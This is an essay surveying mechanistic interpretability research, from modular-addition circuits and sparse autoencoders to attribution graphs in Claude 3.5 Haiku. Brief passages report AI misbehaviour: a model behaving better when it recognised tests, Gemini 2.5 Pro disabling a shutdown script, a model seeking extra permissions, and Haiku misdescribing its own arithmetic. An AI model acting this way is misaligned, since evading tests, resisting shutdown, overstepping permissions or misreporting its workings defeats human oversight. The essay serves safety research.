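McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They say each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that it barely distinguishes, as frequency 14 does with 17 and 25, and the network then picks the number common to all the sets. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives some support to this view. It re-examines the clock network that Zhong and colleagues trained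 and finds the same disc-shaped arrangement of activations as in the pizza network. Researchers were still publishing in February 2026 on exactly how such networks turn waves into sums and why training settles on those waves, as in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

This work shows that an explanation can be complete at one level of detail and have large gaps at the next, but it does not overturn the finding that the computation relies on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their way of tracking training was specific to small networks on this one task.

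### The first attempts on language models

Language models perform many tasks, so researchers started by isolating one. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Barez and colleagues place this study beside the work on modular addition in the field's early history.

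Wang and colleagues traced this to a few groups of attention heads. One group detects that "John" has appeared twice. Another moves this information to the end of the sentence and reduces later heads' attention to the repeated name, and a final group copies the name that remains. Other heads make the correct answer less likely, and some take over the copying when researchers disable the heads that normally do it.

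The circuit kept most, but not all, of the model's preference for the right name when the rest of the model's attention heads were effectively switched off. Later researchers found that the amount it keeps depends considerably on how they switch the other parts off. For instance, replacing a component's activations with their average can give a different result from replacing them with activations from another sentence. The circuit also explains only how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences built from a small set of templates. It does not explain most of what the model does.

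In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They studied how it picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Their tools still worked at that size, and they found a small set of components that produced the letter. Some attention heads seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "the third item", which would let the model find the matching letter.

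That explanation worked well for ordinary questions with options labelled A to D. When the researchers labelled the options with random letters, it accounted for only part of what the heads did. Someone who had seen only the ordinary questions might have thought the explanation was complete. This matters because an explanation meant to reassure people about a model has to hold in situations the researchers did not examine. Later work on production models, including Anthropic's circuit tracing, uses different tools and mostly does not try to explain the model in full.

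### Training networks to be easier to read

Researchers can also change the network instead of improving the tools. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and a single weight can do different things in many circuits. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has few connections.

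The researchers then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task and measured how much was left. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely reduced the model's performance on the task. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections.

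*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one by one. The same was not true of ordinary models, including Pythia-70m, a small language model used for comparison.

These results are better than any obtained by taking apart an ordinary model of similar ability, but they apply to models built to be readable. A company would have to accept the drawbacks of training its product this way, or find a way to use a readable model to understand the one it sells. OpenAI's researchers have tried the second option by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. A bridge would help most if both models computed in the same way. Matching outputs would not establish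 this, since two networks can add the same numbers by different methods.

### The networks that nobody has fully explained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, has set a much stricter test with far smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but still does not fully understand it.

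ARC judges an explanation by whether it lets someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples. The usual way to measure accuracy is to run the network on many random inputs and count the mistakes. ARC wants the estimate from the weights to be at least as precise for the same amount of computation.

The smallest network in ARC's case study has ten parameters and reads two numbers. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand, with two neurons. After the network has read both numbers, one neuron holds the second number minus the first and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative results set to zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network points to the first position. If they are 5 and 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and it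 points to the second.

The trained network does nearly the same thing. But in two regions of possible inputs, it multiplies the two numbers by factors that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it can make a mistake when the numbers are almost equal. ARC used the size of that mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured.

ARC has an even stricter test, called surprise accounting, which measures how much luck in the weights an explanation has to assume. The unit is the bit, and one bit is as surprising as correctly predicting a coin flip. The explanation of the ten-parameter network uses about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two pairs of nearly equal factors. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about 40 bits of selection to find such a network. If so, the explanation leaves no part of the network's success looking like luck.

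For the ten-parameter network, ARC checked each region of inputs in turn, but the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others hold related quantities. These quantities are useful because the second-largest number is the maximum once the largest is left out.

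ARC used this idea to design its own 22-neuron network, which is right 99 per cent of the time. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of its design. ARC also could not track how the errors in its approximate descriptions added up. Several people who took up the challenge have since described more of the trained network, though they said in their first accounts that their explanations were still incomplete. One of them found that disabling almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy.

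ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied simple layered networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their method starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It tracks each neuron's average activation, then how pairs of neurons vary together, then more complicated relationships among larger groups. For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

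The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare outputs. With only enough compute for about 5,700 samples, sampling reveals little about how often a model produces an output that occurs once in 570,000 runs. The new method estimated probabilities of that size with a relative error of under 30 per cent. Such estimates would be useful to a developer who worries that a model might, very rarely, do something catastrophic.

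Wu and colleagues do not yet have a method with good guarantees for trained networks. They expect that such a method would need a record of training to identify the structure that training created in the network. They also assume that someone can mathematically define the range of inputs and the dangerous outcome, which is possible for a board game but very hard for deception.

ARC's approach is still relevant to the dispute about alien concepts because, if it succeeded, it could provide evidence about a system's safety without anyone having to understand what the network's activations mean. ARC says its work is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

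### Whether this supports the critics

ARC argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in its collection, so anyone who hopes to explain such a model fully would practically have to explain these networks first. By that standard, the evidence so far favors the critics. Going from 432 parameters to the billions in a modern model would be a huge step. Size is also not the only problem, since nobody has shown that the methods used on the smallest networks extend even to the next one.

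But this failure is different from the one Yudkowsky predicts. The 432-parameter network contains no knowledge that people lack, and "second-largest" is a concept that children understand. The network is hard to explain because many small approximate computations share a few neurons. This strengthens the critics' position in one way, since a superhuman system could have the same problem in addition to any alien concepts. But it is not evidence about whether such concepts will exist or whether people could learn them.

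Very small networks may also be unusually hard to interpret for their size, like the models in the dip of Olah's curve. ARC's own design for finding the second-largest number needed 22 neurons, while the trained network had only 16. A larger network might use a tidier method, but ARC has not fully explained any larger network on this task either, and a larger network would still contain many more computations to explain.

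Many uses of interpretability do not need ARC's standard. The five neurons that ARC described hold the quantities it found, to a good approximation, whatever the other 11 do. Likewise, finding a direction that causes deceptive answers would be a good reason not to release a model, even if researchers understood little else about the model.

Ruling out deception requires explaining much more of a network. Researchers may not have to explain every weight, since they might be able to show that certain parts cannot affect the behaviour they care about. They would still need some limit on what the unexplained parts can do. Yip and colleagues obtained such a limit for one layer of a network that performs addition, but nobody has one for the 432-parameter network.

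## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Many computations share the same neurons in language models, as they do on a far smaller scale in ARC's 432-parameter network. Sparse autoencoders became the field's main attempt to get around this problem. They fall far short of a full explanation, because a sparse autoencoder only lists the features present in an activation, and researchers still have to work out what each feature means and how the model uses it. But researchers can apply sparse autoencoders to commercial models, which nobody can do with ARC's method.

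*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tested the method at Anthropic on a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team had first tried to prevent such mixtures by training models without superposition, but even when only one neuron could be active at a time, neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

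A model with a single on-off neuron shows why. Suppose it must predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If the neuron comes on for only one word, the model gets that word right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron comes on for two words, the model always guesses between two, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron with two meanings, even when nothing overlaps. After this, Bricken and colleagues left the model as it was and tried to untangle its activations.

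### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes in an activation *x* and tries to rebuild it from a small number of features. Its encoder decides how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those strengths:

strength of feature *i*: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

rebuilt activation: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers that the encoder learns for each feature, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and c is a constant offset. The directions form the dictionary, which has many more entries than the activation has numbers because superposition would let the model store that many features.

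Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over billions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one, and it keeps the dictionary faithful to the model. The sparsity term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Multiplying by the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction very long.

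The three arrows from the earlier superposition example show what the sparsity term is for. The stored point (0.8, 0.35) came from feature A at strength 1 and feature B at strength 0.4. The three arrows cancel when added in equal amounts, so infinitely many other combinations give the same point.

| Strengths (A, B, C) | Rebuilt point | Squared error | Total strength | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.5 |
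|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.4, 1 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0 | 4.4 | 0.44 | 2.20 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish between the top two rows. The sparsity term favours the correct one, provided the model uses only a few features at a time. If the sparsity term is weighted too heavily, the bottom row has the lowest total loss and B disappears.

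The sparsity term also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every feature. For a single feature of true strength *s* and estimated strength *f*, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced such side effects with a design that detects whether a feature is present separately from estimating its strength.

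Bricken and colleagues deliberately kept the encoder simple, because a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the model itself can't access. An encoder about as powerful as one of the model's own layers probably would not. They also spent a long time looking for a metric to judge whether the autoencoder was working, and found none that satisfied them. A low loss means that the dictionary is compact and accurate, but its entries may not be the model's own concepts.

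### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on 8 billion activations from the one-layer model and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues worked independently on the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

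It wasn't clear that the method would work on a large model, so Anthropic tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. OpenAI announced a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 a few weeks later.

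| Date | Model | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1 million, 4 million and 34 million |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million |

On an average token, fewer than 300 of the features in Sonnet's dictionaries were active. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were not active on any of the 10 million tokens sampled, which left about 12 million in use.

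Many of the features were easy to recognise. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, and also in photographs, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the dictionary only on text. Others were more abstract. One responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes, so it seems to represent errors in code. Another responded to any function that performs addition, including one that only calls another function that adds.

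These features differ from the model's individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and then predict when each would be active. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features.

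#### What steering showed

To test whether the model uses these features, Templeton and colleagues fixed some of them at artificial strengths. With the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the addition feature turned up, Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Turning up the code-error feature made Sonnet invent an error message for a correct program, and turning it far down made Sonnet predict the output a faulty program would have given without the fault.

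Steering is much better evidence than a list of texts that activate a feature. The researchers chose their labels from those texts alone, and the labels predicted the effects of steering in quite different texts. But most of the demonstrations used strengths that the model never reaches by itself. They show what a feature can do at those strengths, and it might have a subtler role, or several, at its normal strength.

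The dictionaries also contained features for deception, flattery, coups, and hiding one's strength while biding one's time. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since a model can have a feature for lying without actually lying. They said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

Researchers also can't find the important features just by looking for the most active ones. Given an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet correctly supplies "Sacramento". The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five with the largest effect on this answer, but it was only the 70th most active. Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked. Anthropic's later attribution graphs trace the steps behind an answer more systematically.

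#### What the dictionaries left out

The dictionaries accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's activations, so up to 35 per cent could be missing. Variance is a poor guide to what matters, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output. A more direct test is to run the model on activations rebuilt from the dictionary and measure how much worse it performs. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. That loss is serious for anyone worried about advanced AI, because the missing part may include much of what made GPT-4 better than weaker models.

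Some of the gaps follow a pattern. Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. They also checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept usually had its own feature only if it was common enough in the training text. By their estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion features in use. The data needed to train the dictionary would grow in proportion.

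A concept without its own feature may still be captured by a combination of other features. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. Still, the rule suggests that unfamiliar concepts will be hard to find. A new idea that a model uses only when it solves a very hard problem would be among the last to get a feature. Even if it got one, people would have trouble describing it, and all of Sonnet's published examples were concepts they could recognise.

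### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also made scaling sparse autoencoders one of its two main goals. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the team's attempts to apply them. They reasoned that a method that could help with ambitious tasks later should already make some practical task easier.

They chose the task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, phrases designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also disguised some harmless prompts as harmful, for example by asking only how many words an alarming text contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training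 prompts.

Smith and colleagues compared a baseline linear probe on the raw activations with probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the sparse autoencoder probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. They thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should detect the harmful intent, while an ordinary probe might learn a coincidental pattern in the training data.

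The opposite happened. The ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. No single feature could fit even the training prompts. Probes with around 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than with the real activations, or 0.039 lower with the autoencoders trained on conversations. The score measures how often a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one, so a drop of 0.048 means getting about one more pair in twenty wrong. The autoencoder had therefore lost information about harmful intent that was present in the model.

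The reason is less clear. The autoencoders may have failed to learn the right concept, or the model may not use the concept of "harmful intent" as the people who labelled the data understood it. Smith and colleagues say they became less sure during the project that even a perfect dictionary would have won. The autoencoders did help them find a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for questions. The team fixed this before the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe.

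Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on many more datasets, including ones with little data or wrong labels. The features gave no consistent advantage. Sparse autoencoders also looked promising at first for finding flaws in datasets, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team says that early gains repeatedly vanished once they had built a strong alternative.

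There were a few successes by then. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions studies that used features to remove bias from a classifier, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when examples were scarce. But each study covered a single case, and not all made demanding comparisons. Smith and colleagues were more troubled by how hard it was to find good uses after so much investment than by any one failure, which they did not think proved much.

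### Whether the features belong to the model

The practical failures are more worrying because there are several reasons to doubt that the features are the units the model itself uses in its computation.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In the smallest of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco. It split into two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. All three dictionaries were trained on the same model, so none of these counts can be the number of San Francisco concepts the model has.

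The sparsity term also makes features merge. Suppose that every text about the Golden Gate Bridge is also about San Francisco, and that the two features have directions at right angles, each of length 1. Using both at strength 1 adds a penalty of 2λ, but a single direction that combines them can rebuild the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty by adding the San Francisco direction to the bridge feature, and the general San Francisco feature stays inactive on texts about the bridge. Researchers call this feature absorption. It could be a serious problem in a safety check, since a feature that seems to stand for deception might be inactive on one particular kind of deception.

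The features a dictionary learns also depend on the random numbers from which training starts. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same data from Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, using different starting points. Only about 30 per cent of the features recurred. The others may still describe the activations accurately, but there must be many such descriptions, and which one training finds depends partly on chance.

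Thomas Heap and colleagues went further in 2025 and trained dictionaries on language models whose own weights were random. These models had learned nothing, yet their features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. This is probably because text is highly structured and even a random network gives similar activations to similar words. The result undermines the scores more than it undermines Anthropic's steering results, in which amplifying a feature made Claude 3 Sonnet claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, since no feature of an untrained network could produce that behavior.

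The clearest test is to use data for which researchers know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data of this kind. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Sonnet's dictionaries explained a similar share. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial ones, so the recovery rate may not apply to Sonnet. But the result shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its data well and still miss more than 90 per cent of the true features.

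Some of what a dictionary fails to reconstruct in an activation is meaningful, since larger dictionaries pick up recognisable concepts that smaller ones missed. An overseer who found no sign of a dangerous plan among the features therefore could not rule out one in the unreconstructed part.

### Discovery instead of detection

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought Google DeepMind had tested the wrong thing. He argued that a probe limited to a few of a dictionary's concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, even if the dictionary broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand. He found the negative results valuable but thought they counted against interpretability in general as much as against sparse autoencoders. He also did not count the ordinary probe as a success for interpretability, because nobody had used it to understand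 anything.

Marks never expected a complete list of a model's concepts, and he thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, it should already be useful when it is vague and approximate. He thinks most of its value lies in cases where people know what to worry about but have no data that isolates it. One example is Christiano's worry that a model might tell people what they would say themselves instead of what it believes. If the two answers match on every question people can check, no labelled dataset separates them, so a probe can't be trained to tell them apart. Someone who could read the features might still see which kind of answer the model was giving.

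Marks and his co-authors had tried this on a smaller problem, a classifier that relied on gender when guessing people's occupations from their biographies. They removed the features related to gender without needing any data in which gender and occupation weren't correlated. Others later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which Marks admits makes the experiment less impressive. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because developers could put the same effort into collecting better data. That seems right for biographies, but it is less convincing for a model that knows more than its developers, because they couldn't label the right answers with any amount of effort.

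A reader of the post objected that the model might have its own concept, which the reader called "schmarmful", that is close to harmful intent but doesn't match it. A dictionary that captured this concept perfectly would still lose to a probe trained on human labels. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. The objection is a good one, because the experiment measured agreement with a human concept and so could not have detected success at finding a non-human one. But the objection doesn't show that the autoencoders had found such a concept.

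Nanda replied to Marks that many failures, not just this one, had changed his mind, and that sparse autoencoders were most useful for discovery. The two sides largely agree on the second point. Researchers build a probe to detect something they already have in mind, while a dictionary can reveal something they hadn't thought of. Researchers have used dictionaries to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to help uncover an objective that other researchers had hidden. Anthropic was still examining features in 2026, when it investigated Mythos Preview's attempts to gain extra permissions.

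### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders less priority after these results. In December 2025 it announced a broader change, from trying to fully or almost fully reverse engineer networks to "pragmatic interpretability". This means choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and using the simplest method that works.

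This was a large change for Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier reverse-engineered the addition network. He had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field, as he once imagined it, was probably dead. The team regretted much of its work in 2024, when it designed autoencoders with a better balance of accuracy and sparsity. Nobody could say how much a given improvement in that balance mattered, so the team learned little about whether the method was useful.

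Its favourite example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to zero, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They found this direction with a simple steering method, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. The team acknowledges that such a direction could also carry some other concept that itself causes misbehaviour.

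The team did some of its own work without looking inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

The team gives two main reasons for thinking it doesn't need full understanding. First, networks seem to contain some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that nobody has made much progress on. ARC's experience with the 432-parameter network fits this description. Second, if powerful AI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, so methods that work now have a good chance of working then.

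One researcher who commented on the announcement worried that planning backwards from practical goals drives out the curiosity that leads to great discoveries. Newton could not have said in advance what his mechanics would be good for. The researcher also complained that much of AI safety no longer even aims at work that could solve the problem. He thought pragmatic interpretability was more principled than his main targets but still a step in that direction. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could greatly reduce the risk even if no one solves alignment. The team agrees that part of the field should continue with basic science, but thinks researchers are already drawn to it more than its value justifies.

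Leo Gao, who works on weight-sparse models at OpenAI, argued the same month that the ambitious programme was still viable. He pointed to the small circuits his team had found in those models, which so far perform only simple tasks. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six current research directions, so the field as a whole has not chosen between them.

With this move, a leading team at Google DeepMind conceded part of the critics' charge. It had tried to find the true concepts inside large models, and it concluded that its main tool was far from doing so and that complete reverse engineering was out of reach for now. But the team rejects the premise that safety depends on complete reverse engineering. Yudkowsky thinks partial tools will fail when a system becomes smarter than its overseers. The team is betting that these tools will help with earlier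 systems, and perhaps with the first dangerous ones.

The bet is reasonable if those systems are as similar to today's as the team expects. It helps less with alien concepts, because the probes and steering directions that have worked so well depend on examples chosen by people. Sparse autoencoders don't need such examples, so they remain one of the few tools that could at least alert someone to an alien concept. The team still recommends them for exploring what is inside a model, but no longer expects them to transform the field.

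## Tracing individual computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Sparse autoencoders don't show how the features they find lead to an answer. In March 2025, the same month Google DeepMind's team reported its disappointing results, Anthropic published a way to trace some of the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released the previous October. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps the model seems to take from the prompt to one token (a word or part of a word) of its answer.

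### How an attribution graph works

In most layers of a language model, neurons process the information that attention heads have brought to each position in the text. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for these neurons called a transcoder. It receives the same input as a layer's neurons and predicts their output, using only a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder therefore imitates a step in the computation, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes the state between steps.

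Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If a₁ stands for the strengths of the features that read from layer 1, and W₁→₃ for the weights with which they write to layer 3, the predicted output of the neurons in layer 3 is:

ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The cross-layer design makes the graphs shorter, because models often strengthen one concept over several layers. For an analogy about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides the chain if the original model really works through those steps.

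Replacing the neurons with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was very confident. They did not test Haiku's replacement in the same way, but its transcoder, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for the research model's.

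A replacement that often disagrees with the original can't explain it. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, the differences between the neurons' real outputs and the predicted ones. They also copy the original's attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on the others, and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The error terms show how much of the computation remains unexplained.

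Fixing the attention patterns also makes influence easy to calculate. One feature's influence on another is its strength multiplied by the weight connecting them. If feature A has a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to feature C, and feature B has a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.2 to C, then A contributes 1 and B contributes −0.6. C receives 0.4 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The graph shows these contributions from the tokens of the prompt, through the active features, to the possible outputs. Error terms appear as extra inputs that nobody can trace further back.

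Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers prune the graph by keeping the parts that most influence the output, directly or through other features. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, while the graph loses about a fifth of the behaviour it explained. The pruned graph may still have tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

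The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one such check, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention and much worse many layers later. Most tests in the case studies were also coarse, since the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

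### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues chose addition partly because they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, Haiku separately works out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit.

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the second number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combining it with the first | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
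| Property of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The nearby numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to 92. Haiku gets the tens digit from the size estimate, so it doesn't need the carried 1 that the school method uses to get from 8 tens to 9. In this simplified picture, the method works whenever the estimate is within 5 of the true answer. The real graph also has a path of intermediate precision, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

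The middle row of the table is necessary because a feature responds only to the total of its inputs. Suppose a single feature had to recognise every sum of 5, and let p and q be the contributions of the first and second numbers. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) must both pass the feature's threshold. But p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4) together add up to the same amount as those two, so at least one of them also passes, and the feature wrongly responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as "ending in 6 plus ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features because together they work like a memorised addition table.

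Interventions confirmed that the two paths are largely separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The account correctly predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always the new value.

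Haiku uses the same features in text that contains no written sums. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic citations, just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. These cases show that the feature represents a general piece of arithmetic, which someone who had seen it only on written sums might not have guessed.

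Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues had found many separate rules of thumb in the neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues mostly agree but also describe how the rules connect. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence of the clock method, which Nanda's team had discovered in its small network. The descriptions may be compatible, because a position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues think their features show roughly the clock method at high and low precision, though some important features don't fit a description in terms of circles.

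### The model's own account

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before and no sign of the method Haiku had described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the difference. Haiku learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance, and nothing in training required the two to match.

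This is a small, harmless version of Christiano's worry about AI that answers as a person would. Nothing suggests that Haiku was trying to mislead anyone. Its explanation was fluent and mathematically correct but wrong about the mechanism, so asking a model how it works can't replace examining its internal computations.

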